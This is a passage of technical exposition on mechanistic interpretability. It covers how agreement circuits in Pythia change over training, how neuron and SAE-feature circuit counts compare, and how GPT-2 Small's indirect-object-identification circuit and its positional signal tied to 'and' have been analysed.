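Pythia's developers published copies of their models from many points in training, so researchers can check whether the head that carries number in the finished model also carried it earlier. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues did this for Pythia-1B and for ten training runs of Pythia-410M with different random seeds. They used sentences with a prepositional phrase, such as "The guard near the doctors".

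Their measures start from the agreement gap G, the average of log P(right verb) − log P(other verb). G_b is the gap on the original sentences. G_s is the gap on partner sentences whose subject has the other number, scored with the same two verbs in the same order, so it should be negative. For any part of the model,

necessity = (G_b − G_avg) / G_b

sufficiency = (G_b − G_swap) / (G_b − G_s)

where G_avg is the gap after they replace the part's activations with averages, and G_swap is the gap after they replace them with values from the partner sentence. In the finished Pythia-1B, G_b is 3.48 and G_s is −3.48. Averaging the circuit they finally settled on lowers the gap to 0.76, which gives a necessity of (3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48, or 0.78. Swapping it gives −2.29 and a sufficiency of (3.48 + 2.29) / 6.96, or 0.83.

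Sufficiency is an easier test than faithfulness because the rest of the model keeps running normally on the original sentence. This circuit's sufficiency of 0.83 therefore can't be compared directly with the annotated feature circuits' faithfulness of 0.21.

At step 512 of the 143,000 training steps, every run got less than 2 per cent of the sentence pairs right, because the models gave the singular verb a higher probability whatever the subject was. By step 2,000, the median Pythia-410M run got 97 per cent right and Pythia-1B got 99 per cent. Accuracy then fell slightly, to 92 and 95 per cent respectively by the end of training.

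Although this behaviour stayed nearly constant, the parts of the model responsible for it kept changing. Yao and colleagues measured the size of the smallest set of neurons at the subject that reached 50 per cent on both measures. In Pythia-1B, the set shrank from 555 neurons at step 2,000 to 21 at step 18,000, and ended at 31. In eight of the ten smaller runs, it shrank from between 345 and 766 neurons to between 6 and 58. In the other two, the number jumped back up during setbacks in training, and one run still needed 255 neurons at the end.

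The heads that carry number information also changed during training. At step 2,000, two heads in layer 15 of Pythia-1B carried most of it. By step 18,000 the leading head was L13H7, and at the end of training its necessity was 67 per cent and its sufficiency 68 per cent. (The Gemma head has the same label by coincidence, since head numbering is arbitrary.) The leading head changed in six of the ten smaller runs too. A claim that a particular head carries number therefore holds for one training run at one point in training.

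### Eighteen neurons and one head

For the fully trained Pythia-1B, Yao and colleagues built a circuit of ten MLP neurons at the subject in layers 1 to 12, the head L13H7, and eight MLP neurons at the last word in layers 14 and 15. They gathered 21 candidate neurons, mostly with relevance patching and partly by hand, then dropped the three whose removal had the least effect. They acknowledge that this involved judgement calls and that the circuit is not the complete mechanism.

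The ten subject neurons respond to plurals. One of them has an average activation of 3.6 on plural nouns and about −0.1 on singular nouns and non-nouns. These neurons therefore don't distinguish a singular subject from the absence of a noun. Of the eight neurons at the last word, three promote the right verb form and five oppose it. Replacing the activation of each opposing neuron with its average widens the agreement gap by 25 per cent.

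The head and all the MLP neurons in these layers and positions together have a necessity of 83 per cent and a sufficiency of 88 per cent. The circuit nearly matches this, at 78 and 83 per cent, with the head and only 18 neurons, about one six-thousandth of the total. The head accounts for much of the circuit's performance, since it reaches 67 and 68 per cent alone.

The head's contribution can be narrowed further, to a single direction in its 256-dimensional output. Yao and colleagues found this direction with distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that swapping an activation's component along it has the same effect on the output as changing the input. The direction scores 71 per cent on both necessity and sufficiency, slightly more than the whole head, while the other 255 dimensions together score slightly below zero on both. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic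 Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) warns that such learned methods can overfit. The direction worked on new sentences, but these all had a prepositional phrase, like the ones it was trained on.

They tested the circuit as a whole more widely:

| Sentences | Example | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | The guard near the doctors | 78% | 83% |
| Clause with the guard as its subject | The guard that liked the doctor | 86% | 89% |
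| Clause with the guard as its object | The guard that the doctor liked | 76% | 80% |
| No interruption | The guard | 67% | 78% |
| 80 sentences from Wikipedia | The walls of the nave | 73% | 82% |

Yao and colleagues found the circuit on prepositional phrases, which makes its results on relative clauses impressive. These clauses are easier than "The girls that the teachers see", though, because they contain only singular nouns and past-tense verbs. The Wikipedia sentences are natural, but nearly all consist of a noun and a prepositional phrase, so they mainly test new vocabulary.

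The team also moved the circuit's activations between structures. Putting activations from sentences like "The guard that liked the doctor" into prepositional-phrase sentences with a subject of the opposite number moved the verb preference 97 per cent of the way to the other form, and the reverse transfer moved it 78 per cent. This supports, without using a dictionary, the claim of Marks and colleagues that models handle the two structures in mostly the same way. Activations from either kind of interrupted sentence also moved the preference 85 to 93 per cent of the way in sentences with no interruption, although transfers in the other direction moved it less than 60 per cent. These results count against two wholly separate mechanisms for adjacent and separated subjects, at least in this model.

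The circuit's sufficiency drops to 42 per cent when an adverb follows the prepositional phrase, as in "The guard near the doctors often", but stays above 80 per cent when extra adjectives or an opening phrase are added. Yao and colleagues suggest that the neurons at the last word may work only directly after a noun phrase.

### Why the neuron counts differ

Two things explain why Yao and colleagues counted only eighteen neurons, while Marks and colleagues needed about 1,500 for half of the performance of a much smaller model. One is the difference between sufficiency and faithfulness. The other is that Marks and colleagues counted coordinates of component outputs and of the residual stream, whereas Yao and colleagues counted neurons inside the MLP layers.

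Suppose one of these inner neurons in Pythia-1B is active only on plural nouns. The plural signal is then a single node inside the layer. The layer's second matrix turns the neuron's activation into a vector of 2,048 numbers, most of them non-zero, so the signal is spread over as many as 2,048 nodes in the layer's output. Each of those nodes also contains contributions from other neurons.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues compared circuits of inner neurons with circuits of MLP output coordinates in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, using the four agreement structures of Marks and colleagues. The inner-neuron circuits were about 100 times smaller. They attribute this to the non-linear function, which acts on each inner neuron separately and so encourages distinct signals to line up with distinct neurons during training. Nothing comparable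 encourages signals to line up with individual output coordinates.

The choice of units closed only part of the gap between neurons and SAE features. When Arora and colleagues selected nodes by averaging the gradient over ten points, SAE features still gave somewhat smaller circuits than inner neurons. When they used relevance patching instead, the difference disappeared, and about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Inner neurons also came close to SAE features in Gemma-2-2B, where an SAE dictionary about four times as large made little difference.

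| Account | Model | Unit | Size | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Pythia-70M | Output and residual coordinates | about 1,500 | half, by faithfulness |
| Marks and colleagues | Pythia-70M | SAE features and error nodes | about 100 | most, by faithfulness |
| Arora and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Neurons inside MLPs | about 200 | nearly all, by faithfulness |
| Yao and colleagues | Pythia-1B | Neurons inside MLPs and one head | 18 and a head | 83%, by sufficiency |

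These counts are compatible because they cover different parts of the computation. The circuits of about 200 neurons include only MLP neurons and leave the attention layers intact, so their count excludes the step that retrieves the subject's grammatical number. The feature circuits have to include nodes for that step.

The remaining argument for using features on this task is mostly that they are easier to label. Inner neurons need no extra training and leave no error nodes, but they can be hard to interpret. For example, the automatic description of one influential Llama neuron mentions the Portuguese word "podem" ("they can"), but Arora and colleagues concluded from its examples that it responds to plural subjects in English.

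### Boundary words and trackers without a dictionary

The feature circuit's number detectors closely match the ten plural neurons in Pythia-1B, and its verb form discriminators closely match neuron 2069 in Gemma 2B. At these two steps, the feature and neuron accounts describe the same mechanism in different terms. The attention head accounts are more specific about the step in between. They identify which head brings the subject's number to the last word and show that this information travels along essentially one direction.

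The boundary pathway is a harder case. The feature circuit has nodes on "that", so some information about the subject's number must pass through it. Ferrando and Costa-jussà overwrote the residual stream in Gemma 2B and also found that, in the middle layers, both "that" and the verb after it hold information about the subject. Yao and colleagues swapped only what head L13H7 receives from one word at a time. In the fully trained Pythia-1B, the subject scored 0.38 and the preposition 0.18, while "the" and the last word scored almost nothing. At training step 8,000, the preposition scored only 0.01.

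So interventions on an attention head are enough to find a route through the word that opens the phrase. Marks and colleagues described this route first, but by this reference's standard it doesn't count as a mechanism added by feature-level analysis, because analyses without features also find it. Their feature labels could still refine the explanation if the opening word matters as a boundary and does more than hold a copy of the subject's number.

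The neurons that Arora and colleagues list for Llama fit better with the idea that information is copied from the subject to the preposition. Of the four strongest neurons at the preposition, three are also among the strongest at the subject, including one for plural nouns in several languages and the one for plural subjects. The automatic description of the fourth mentions the word "or" after nouns. None of the four is labelled as a neuron for prepositions or for the start of a phrase.

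However, relevance patching treats the attention pattern as fixed, so it would miss boundary detectors that change where a later head attends by marking the start of a phrase. The feature circuit also misses pure boundary markers, because its sentence pairs never change the boundary. Neither account therefore explains why the head attends to "guard" and not "doctors".

Some results hint that the end of the noun phrase matters. The Pythia-1B circuit works on "The guard that the doctor liked", which ends in a verb, but fails after "often", so its last neurons may depend on the end of the whole noun phrase, whatever the final word is. In Llama, one of the strongest neurons at the last word is active at the end of joined names such as "Bagby and Nimer". But joined names are also plural, so this neuron could be another number detector.

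Number trackers have only a partial counterpart among heads and neurons. Llama's neuron for plural subjects is in the circuit at the subject, the preposition and the last word, so it persists as a tracker must. A tracker must also switch off inside a nested phrase of the other number and switch back on afterwards, and Arora and colleagues do not report whether this neuron does. The tracker is the strongest candidate for an added mechanism in the feature circuits for agreement, but the intervention that would confirm it has not been done.

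## What the positional signal says in indirect object identification

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary", because John is the one giving and the drink most likely goes to the other person. Researchers call this task indirect object identification, or IOI, because "Mary" is the indirect object of "gave". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-2 Small on 100,000 such sentences generated from 15 templates. The model gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated name in 99.3 per cent of the sentences, and the average logit difference across all of them was 3.56.

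A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out the one that appears twice and giving the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 attention heads that does roughly this. As far as they knew, it was the most detailed explanation yet of a natural behaviour of a language model. But they could not work out what one of the circuit's signals meant, and two years later a study of sparse features proposed an answer.

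### From the second "John" to "Mary"

Wang and colleagues used path patching to work backwards from the model's output. They ran the model on an IOI sentence and replaced one head's output with what that head produces on a sentence with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Tom gave a drink to". They let this change reach only a chosen set of later components. If the logit difference fell, the route from the head to those components mattered.

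They sorted the heads into seven classes. A label such as 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9.

| Class | Heads | Active at | Attends mainly to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | second "John" |
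| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" | "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | eight heads in layers 9 to 11 | "to" | names, in varying patterns |

The model detects the repetition at the second "John", in two ways. Duplicate-token heads attend straight back to the first "John". The other way takes two steps. A previous-token head copies "John" forward to the next word, "went", and an induction head at the second "John" then attends to "went" because the copy there matches the current word. (A later section explains induction heads in detail.)

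The S in "S-inhibition heads" stands for the subject, "John". At the final "to", these heads attend to the second "John" and copy the information that earlier heads wrote there. This information enters the queries of the name movers and makes them attend less to "John". When Wang and colleagues blocked this path, the name movers' attention shifted from "Mary" to the first "John".

The name movers then copy the name they attend to. To check this, Wang and colleagues passed names through each head's value and output matrices, as if the head attended only to that name. For the name movers, the name was among the five most likely tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

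The negative name movers instead lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedging protects the model from large errors.

The researchers found the backup name movers by accident. Ablating all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over the copying. The researchers suspect that dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a model, causes this backup behavior, but they did not test this.

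### How well the 26 heads reproduce the behaviour

When Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside the circuit, the average logit difference was 0.46 below that of the full model, so the circuit kept 87 per cent of the performance. The 87 per cent cannot be compared with the 0.21 for the annotated agreement circuits, because they left all the MLP layers running. Removing any one MLP layer after the first did little harm, but removing all of them made the model unable to do the task. The circuit therefore describes how attention moves information, but not what the MLPs contribute.

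The researchers' completeness test removes the same heads from the circuit and the full model, then checks whether the two still perform alike. The two did perform alike when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the worst case, they found sets whose removal opened a gap of 3.09 between the two, nearly as large as the original logit difference. The model must therefore have ways of doing the task that the circuit leaves out.

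The circuit also led to a successful prediction. If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating the other name as well should confuse it. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", before the one in which John gives something away. The model preferred "John" 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent when the added sentence was about John.

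### A position that nobody had pinned down

The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", yet they steer the name movers away from the first one. Wang and colleagues found that they do this with a token signal, which carries the identity of the repeated name, and a positional signal, which carries some information about where that name first appeared.

To separate the positional signal from the token signal, the researchers replaced the S-inhibition heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", swapping the names in the opening clause reverses the positional signal but leaves "John" as the repeated name. Putting random names in the same places keeps the positional signal and removes the token signal. The token signal is reversed when it indicates "Mary" as the repeated name.

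| Token signal | Original positional signal | Reversed positional signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The entries are average logit differences. Reversing only the positional signal is enough to make the model prefer "John", while reversing only the token signal is not. Wang and colleagues summarise the results as

logit difference ≈ 2.31 P + 0.99 T

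where P is 1 for the original positional signal and −1 for the reversed one, and T is 1, 0 or −1 for the original, random or reversed token signal. The positional signal therefore has more than twice the effect of the token signal. It comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Changing it in those heads' outputs produced at least 88 per cent of the fall that came from changing it in the S-inhibition heads, whereas changing only the names produced less than 8 per cent.

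But exchanging "Mary" and "John" changes how far the first "John" is from the start of the sentence, how far it is from the second "John", whether it is the first or second name, and whether it comes before or after "and". The signal could encode any of these.

Wang and colleagues found that the names' distance from the start doesn't matter. When they took outputs from sentences with longer openings, which shift all the names by the same amount, the logit difference barely changed (3.57, against 3.56). They expected the signal to be mostly about the distance between the two "Johns", but left this open as one of the most interesting directions for further work. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, instead described it as a signal not to attend to the first name or not to attend to the second.

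### Three features that depend on "and"

In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE on the attention output of every layer of GPT-2 Small. They first checked which SAEs were good enough for indirect object identification by replacing each layer's output with its reconstruction. In layers 1 to 6, the logit difference hardly changed. In layer 0 and layers 7 to 11, the reconstructions were noticeably worse, so they could not draw a complete feature circuit from the first word to the last. The S-inhibition heads and name movers are all in layers 7 to 11, but the main induction heads are in layers 5 and 6, where the SAEs work well.

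Hundreds of layer 5 features are active at the second "John" on at least one prompt. Kissane and colleagues set them to zero one at a time, and only three reduced the average logit difference by more than 0.2. Removing the error node had little effect. The same three features stood out when the researchers removed each feature only from the values that the S-inhibition heads copy, the route Wang and colleagues had found.

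All three features are active on repeated tokens, depending on where the token appeared earlier. Two are active when it appeared before "and", and matter most for sentences that open with "John and Mary". The third is active when it appeared after "and", and matters for sentences that open with "Mary and John". The researchers found similar features in layers 3 and 6 without looking for them, by picking out the features with the largest effects.

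People can get these labels wrong, as with the layer 3 feature. Kissane and colleagues describe it as active on a token whose earlier occurrence was followed by "and" or "or". In most of the examples they print, "and" or "or" comes before the earlier occurrence, as in "and Flores" and "or satellite".

An induction head attends to the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current word, which may explain why its output would depend on "and". In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025), Haklay, Orgad and colleagues lay out the two name orders token by token. In "When John and Mary went", the word after the first "John" is "and", so an induction head at the second "John" attends to "and". In "When Mary and John went", it attends to "went". A head that copies something from the word it attends to will give different outputs in the two cases, although its attention pattern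 looks like ordinary induction in both. This would account for the two features about names before "and". It would account for the feature for names after "and" only if "went" carried some information about the "and" two words earlier.

In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024), Makelov, Lange and Nanda also studied dictionary features in this circuit, and described the features of the induction heads by whether a name is first or second. In IOI sentences, the second name is always the one after "and", so dictionary features on these sentences alone could not show which of the two properties the signal represents. Kissane and colleagues looked at examples from ordinary text, where repeated words follow "and" in many other kinds of phrase.

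### Changing everything except "and", then only "and"

Kissane and colleagues then tested their interpretation of the signal without an SAE. They ran the model on an original IOI prompt but replaced the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with those from an altered prompt. The altered prompts below are illustrative examples of the changes Kissane and colleagues list.

| Change | Example of an altered prompt | Logit difference kept |
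|---|---|---|
| New names, filler at the start, filler between the two mentions | It was a nice day. When Anna and Peter went to the store at the end of the road, Peter gave a drink to | 93% |
| "And" becomes "alongside" | When Mary alongside John went to the store, John gave a drink to | 43% |

The percentages use a scale on which the original activations score 100 and setting the two outputs to zero scores 0:

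share kept = (LD_altered − LD_zero) / (LD_original − LD_zero)

where LD is the average logit difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original logit difference is 3.5 and that it falls to 1.5 when both outputs are zero. Keeping 93 per cent would then mean a logit difference of 3.36, and keeping 43 per cent would mean 2.36. In this example, the model would still choose "Mary" in both tests. The percentages tell us how much of these two layers' contribution at one word survives, and a score of 43 per cent doesn't mean that the model gets most of the sentences wrong.

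The 93 per cent result is strong evidence against the guess that the signal is mostly the distance between the two mentions, since the filler changes that distance. The small loss also fits Wang and colleagues' finding that these heads carry little information about which name is repeated. But "Peter" is still both the second name and the name after "and", so we can't tell from this test which of the two matters.

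The "alongside" test is meant to do that. "John" is still the second name, at the same distance from its repetition, but more than half of the contribution disappears. Kissane and colleagues conclude that the signal is not a general marker for the second name in the sentence. They repeated the test with five other replacements, and the share of the contribution that remained was 68 per cent with "plus", 47 per cent with "with", 35 per cent with a comma, 33 per cent with "besides" and 29 per cent with "including".

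### What the remaining 43 per cent could be

Kissane and colleagues propose that the positional signal depends only on whether the name comes before or after "and". If so, changing "and" should remove nearly all of the signal's contribution, but it doesn't.

The scale may explain part of this result. Its zero point comes from setting the outputs of two layers to zero, which removes everything they add at that word, including whatever they add in every sentence. Almost any normal activation would restore some of what was removed, even if it carried no useful information about position. The averages that Wang and colleagues used, which come from sentences with no repeated name, would make a fairer zero point.

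The features might also respond to words other than "and". "Plus", the replacement that preserves the most, is probably also the closest to "and" in meaning. The layer 3 feature is also active after "or" and "&". If these features detect linked pairs in general, "alongside" and "with" might activate them weakly, and calling them "and" features would be too narrow. Measuring the three layer 5 features on the "alongside" prompts would test this directly.

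Or there could be a second positional signal, about order or distance, which "alongside" leaves intact. The tests do not rule this out, because the name after "and" is always the second name in these templates. A prompt such as "When Mary saw John and waved, John gave a drink to" would separate order from position relative to "and", since "John" is the second name but comes before "and". One could copy the outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" from this prompt into the original one. A large fall in the logit difference would suggest that the side of "and" matters, and a small one would suggest that order does.

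These explanations are compatible. The experiments give good evidence that "and" supplies much of the signal, but they don't support "solely".

### A refinement, and a possible added mechanism

The result is a refinement by the standard of this reference. Wang and colleagues had already found the route from the induction heads through the S-inhibition heads to the name movers, and had shown that it carries positional information. Kissane and colleagues explained much of what that information is. They used SAE features to form their hypothesis, but their main evidence comes from swapping whole attention outputs, without the SAE.

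A name mover's attention depends on a query at "to" and a key at each name. Wang and colleagues studied only the queries, because they expected the keys to contain little task-specific information. Kissane and colleagues also describe something closer to an added mechanism, which involves the keys. They followed one path, from layer 5 through S-inhibition head 8.6 to name mover 9.9, and split its contribution to the attention score for the second name in the sentence into pairs of features. The two important key-side features appear to be active on names after "and".

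These pairs lower the attention to the repeated name when it follows "and", as the name "S-inhibition" suggests, and raise the attention to the other name when the repeated name comes before "and". In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", head 8.6 would therefore steer the name mover towards "Mary" as well as away from "John". Ge and colleagues drew separate feature circuits for the two orders, which the next section compares.

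Eight pairs of features account for 62 per cent of the variance in this path's scores over 100 prompts. The terms that involve an error node together account for about 15 per cent. These figures come from splitting the attention score into a sum of terms, not from an intervention. To confirm the mechanism, one would have to remove the "name after 'and'" information from the key at "Mary" and check that the name mover attends less to that token.

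Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, found something very similar without an SAE. Their method splits the matrix that a head uses to compute attention scores into separate directions. It then finds which earlier components make the head attend to a particular word, and which directions they write along to do so. A language model labels these signals from examples.

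In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that the language model labelled "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 adds the same signal at "to", and head 9.9 attends from "to" to "Kelly" because the two signals match. These are the two heads that Kissane and colleagues examined, with matching information in the query and the key. When the correct name is the first of the two, the signals have vaguer labels about parallel or repeated structure.

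Franco and colleagues warn that the labels are suggestive, not conclusive. They also found that removing groups of traced signals often affected performance on the task, which is better evidence than the labels. Their label suggests a way to reconcile the earlier readings. The model may track which member of a linked pair a name is, using "and" as its main cue that there is a pair. This would fit the result for "plus" and explain why "first or second name" had seemed a reasonable description.

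### Other sentences and other models

All 15 templates join the two names with "and", so the finding is about how GPT-2 Small handles such pairs. We can't infer from it what the model does with "Mary met John at the store, and John gave a drink to". The "alongside" test doesn't show this either, because only two layers' outputs at one word come from the altered prompt. The later heads still run on a sentence with "and", and their keys may be suited to "and" in particular. On a sentence with "alongside" throughout, the model might use a different but equally effective signal, or rely more on the token signal.

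Other languages provide a partial check because they have their own words for "and". Franco and colleagues traced IOI circuits in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese in mGPT, a multilingual model. The circuits grouped first by the order of the names and then by language. Some of what distinguishes the two orders therefore seems to be shared between languages, so it can't depend entirely on the English word. They report a similar pattern for Gemma-2 2B. They did not replace the linking word in any language, which would test this dependence more directly.

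The result may not carry over even to another small English model. Franco and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small's circuits split cleanly into two groups by name order, while those of Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, split into many smaller groups by the wording of the template. Similar heads can evidently pass different information, because Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found a familiar chain of heads in Pythia-160M in *Talking Heads* (2024): an induction head feeds an inhibition head, which acts on a name mover.

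Some models may also rely less on the positional signal. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) follows the training of a head in Pythia-160M that ends up suppressing the repeated name. The head's attention to the second mention of the name rose from 0.009 at step 2,000 to 0.849 by step 3,000 and 0.934 at the end of training. Its output lowers the name's score directly, whereas GPT-2 Small's S-inhibition heads change where the name movers attend. Lowering the score of "John" directly requires information about which name is repeated, but not about where it first appeared.

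*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports the same kind of direct suppression in OLMo, one of three models it compares, each with roughly one billion parameters. The models differ considerably in which heads matter. Ablating the heads that attend to the previous token cuts IOI performance by 82 percentage points in one model but slightly improves it in OLMo.

In larger models, there may be no small group of heads to test. *Test, then Route* (2026) looked for name movers in Gemma-3-4B, and the strongest head accounted for only 27 per cent of the change in the logit difference when the two names swapped roles. Three of the ten highest-ranked heads did not copy names. To repeat the "alongside" experiment in such a model, researchers would first have to find which layers bring positional information to the repeated name, then probably swap the outputs of many of those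 layers at once.

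## Two name orders, the same heads and different features

Swapping "Mary" and "John" in the opening clause of an indirect object sentence leaves the right answer unchanged but reverses the positional signal. Ge and colleagues traced GPT-2 Small on two prompts: "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" and "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to". The model predicts "Mary" both times. They report that the two circuits involve the same attention heads but completely different features. If so, describing the circuits only by their heads misses a difference between two mechanisms.

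### Working back from the answer

Ge and colleagues trained an SAE on the output of every attention layer and a transcoder for every MLP layer, each with 24,576 features. With the attention pattern fixed, they scored each active feature v by its activation times the slope of the answer's logit:

score_v = a_v · ∂logit / ∂a_v

The usual procedure scores all features, then discards those below a threshold. Ge and colleagues instead use hierarchical attribution, which works backward from the logit and discards a weak feature as soon as it is scored, before any of its gradient reaches earlier features. Suppose an early feature affects the answer only through six later ones, and each of the six adds 0.1 to the logit, all of it due to the early feature. With a threshold of 0.3, the usual procedure drops the six but keeps the early feature with a score of 0.6, even though nothing connects it to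 the answer any more. Hierarchical attribution drops all seven. On 20 indirect object prompts, it consistently recovered more of the logit than the usual procedure did with the same number of nodes.

Because the threshold is positive, this procedure also discards every feature that lowers the answer's logit, so the graphs show only what supports "Mary".

The pruned graph shows which heads matter, and Ge and colleagues then split those heads' attention scores into pairs of features.

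### Four groups of features for four classes of heads

They matched the features in these graphs to the classes of heads that Wang and colleagues had found.

| Feature group | What the features represent | Heads that Ge and colleagues name | Class of head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preceding | Which word came just before | 2.2, 3.2, 4.1 | Previous-token |
| Induction | What followed the current word last time | 5.5, 6.9 | Induction |
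| Association | Which earlier name to retrieve | 7.3, 7.6, 8.10 | S-inhibition |
| Name mover | The name to predict | 9.6, 9.9 | Name mover |

This is the clearest case of relabelling so far. A previous-token head's output contains features for the previous word, and a name mover's output contains features for a name. Anyone who knew the head-level circuit could have predicted all four rows.

Seven of these ten heads belong to the circuit of Wang and colleagues, but 3.2, 4.1 and 7.6 do not. Heads 4.1 and 7.6 may be misprints, because each differs by a single digit from a head that does belong (4.11 and 7.9). The table also has no row for duplicate-token heads or negative name movers. The method could not have found negative name movers, because they lower the logit for "Mary".

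### When the answer follows "and"

The features give more detail than the heads about what information passes along this chain. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", the first steps prepare the two names for later use. At "and", a feature marks that the previous word was "John". At "Mary", a similar feature marks that the previous word was "and". This feature combines with the one for "Mary" itself to produce what Ge and colleagues call a consecutive-entity feature, which marks the second member of a pair of the form "A and B".

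At the second "John", an induction head attends to the word after the first "John". That word is "and", so the head copies it and activates an "and" induction feature. This feature makes "and" more likely as the next word, which doesn't help here because the next word is "gave". But it also leaves a record that "and" followed the first "John".

Entity-indicator features are active at the final "to". They respond to prepositions and transitive verbs, which often come before a name or an object. The record from the second "John" also reaches this position and activates a consecutive-entity association feature. This feature enters the queries of the name movers, where it matches the consecutive-entity feature in the key at "Mary", so the name movers attend to "Mary" and copy it.

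### When the answer comes first

In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to", Ge and colleagues found a centred-entity feature at "Mary", which is active on the first mention of a name or object that seems important. GPT-4 described the feature as responding to people or objects likely to be an article's main topic. No feature at "Mary" can identify it as the name before "and", because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and nothing it computes at "Mary" can depend on a later word.

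The induction step also changes. The word after the first "John" is now "went", so the induction head attends to "went". Ge and colleagues found a feature there that gathers information from several earlier words, mainly "and", and marks that a pair of the form "A and B" has just occurred. The induction head copies this information to the second "John".

This step fills a gap in Kissane and colleagues' account. They described a feature for repeated names that had first appeared after "and". That feature made sense only if "went" held some information about "and", and this trace suggests that it does.

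At "to", the copied information activates a centred-entity association feature. This feature matches the centred-entity feature at "Mary" when the name movers compute their attention scores. The name movers then copy "Mary" as before.

Ge and colleagues describe this last step in two ways. In the main text, they write that the repeated "John" suppresses the consecutive-entity association feature, and the model retrieves the centred entity instead. In the appendix, they write that the information about the pair directly supports the centred-entity association feature. Both could be true, but a graph that keeps only positive contributions can show only the second.

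They also note that the two routes are asymmetric. A consecutive-entity feature picks out one member of a pair, while a centred-entity feature could be active on any important name. They consider this reasonable because another important name earlier in the text could also be a correct answer.

One could test this difference without an SAE by adding a sentence about a third person, such as "Anna was bored", before each prompt. "Anna" would then probably be a centred entity too. If the two routes work as described, "Anna" should compete more strongly with "Mary" when the prompt begins "When Mary and John" than when it begins "When John and Mary".

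### How different the two circuits are

Ge and colleagues' appendix lists the main features for each prompt, and several have the same role in both. This contradicts their claim that the features are completely different.

| Role | "When John and Mary …" | "When Mary and John …" |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the current word | "John", "and" and "Mary" features | Same |
| Mark that a name or object may come next | Entity indicator | Same |
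| Mark that the previous word was "John" | "John" preceding | Same |
| Mark the answer | Consecutive entity, partly from "and" preceding | Centred entity |
| Supply the induction head | "And", at the word "and" | "And"-connected entities preceding, at "went" |
| Keep a record at the second "John" | "And" induction | "And"-connected entities induction |
| Direct the name movers | Consecutive-entity association | Centred-entity association |
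| Copy the answer | Name mover | Name mover |

Half of the roles in the table, including the first and last steps, have the same kind of feature in both columns. The features that differ all depend on which name came first.

Even the real differences may not reflect two mechanisms. Suppose GPT-2 represents name order along a single direction, with a positive value when the answer comes first and a negative value when it comes second. SAE coefficients cannot be negative, so a dictionary would need two features for this one variable. The traces would then contain different features even though the model ran the same procedure both times. Wang and colleagues already treated name order as one variable with two values, so on their account we would expect roughly the feature differences found at the second "John" and at "to".

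The marks on the names are more informative because they show an asymmetry absent from the head-level circuit. The model can mark a name as coming after "and" but not as coming before it. Both marks may still be present in both prompts. In "When John and Mary", "John" is the first mention of a name, so the centred-entity feature should be active there, judging by its label. It would be missing from the trace because it doesn't help to predict "Mary".

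These findings come from one prompt per name order, and Ge and colleagues removed every error node before tracing. In layers 5 to 9, which contain most of the chain, the attention SAEs explain 77 to 82 per cent of the variance and the transcoders explain 73 to 76 per cent. The graphs therefore leave out the remaining 18 to 27 per cent, some of which may matter for the answer.

They didn't switch off any of these features in the original model to check their effect. The account of what the induction heads pass on is a plausible refinement. The separate marks on the two names could be an additional mechanism, but by this reference's standard it is untested. One could test it by removing the centred-entity direction from the keys at "Mary" and measuring how much the name movers still attend to her name in each order.

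### A dictionary made from labels

It would be easier to judge these features if we had a good dictionary to compare them with. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda built one from three labels that they could read off each prompt: the answer, the repeated name, and which of the two came first. They approximated each activation as

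a ≈ ā + u_answer + u_repeated + u_order

where ā is the average activation over all prompts. Each feature u is the average over prompts with one particular label, minus ā. Suppose that one coordinate of an activation averages 1.0 over all prompts and 1.6 over prompts where the answer comes first. The feature for "answer first" then has the value 0.6 in that coordinate.

They used 20,000 prompts to compute such features for the queries, keys, values and outputs of the 26 heads in the known circuit. They then ran the same tests on this dictionary and two kinds of SAE, one trained only on indirect object prompts and the other on ordinary web text.

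The first test checks whether the features contain what the model needs. To test sufficiency, the researchers replaced each activation with its reconstruction and measured the logit difference. To test necessity, they removed the reconstruction, kept the remainder and the average, and measured whether performance fell as far as it does when only the average is left.

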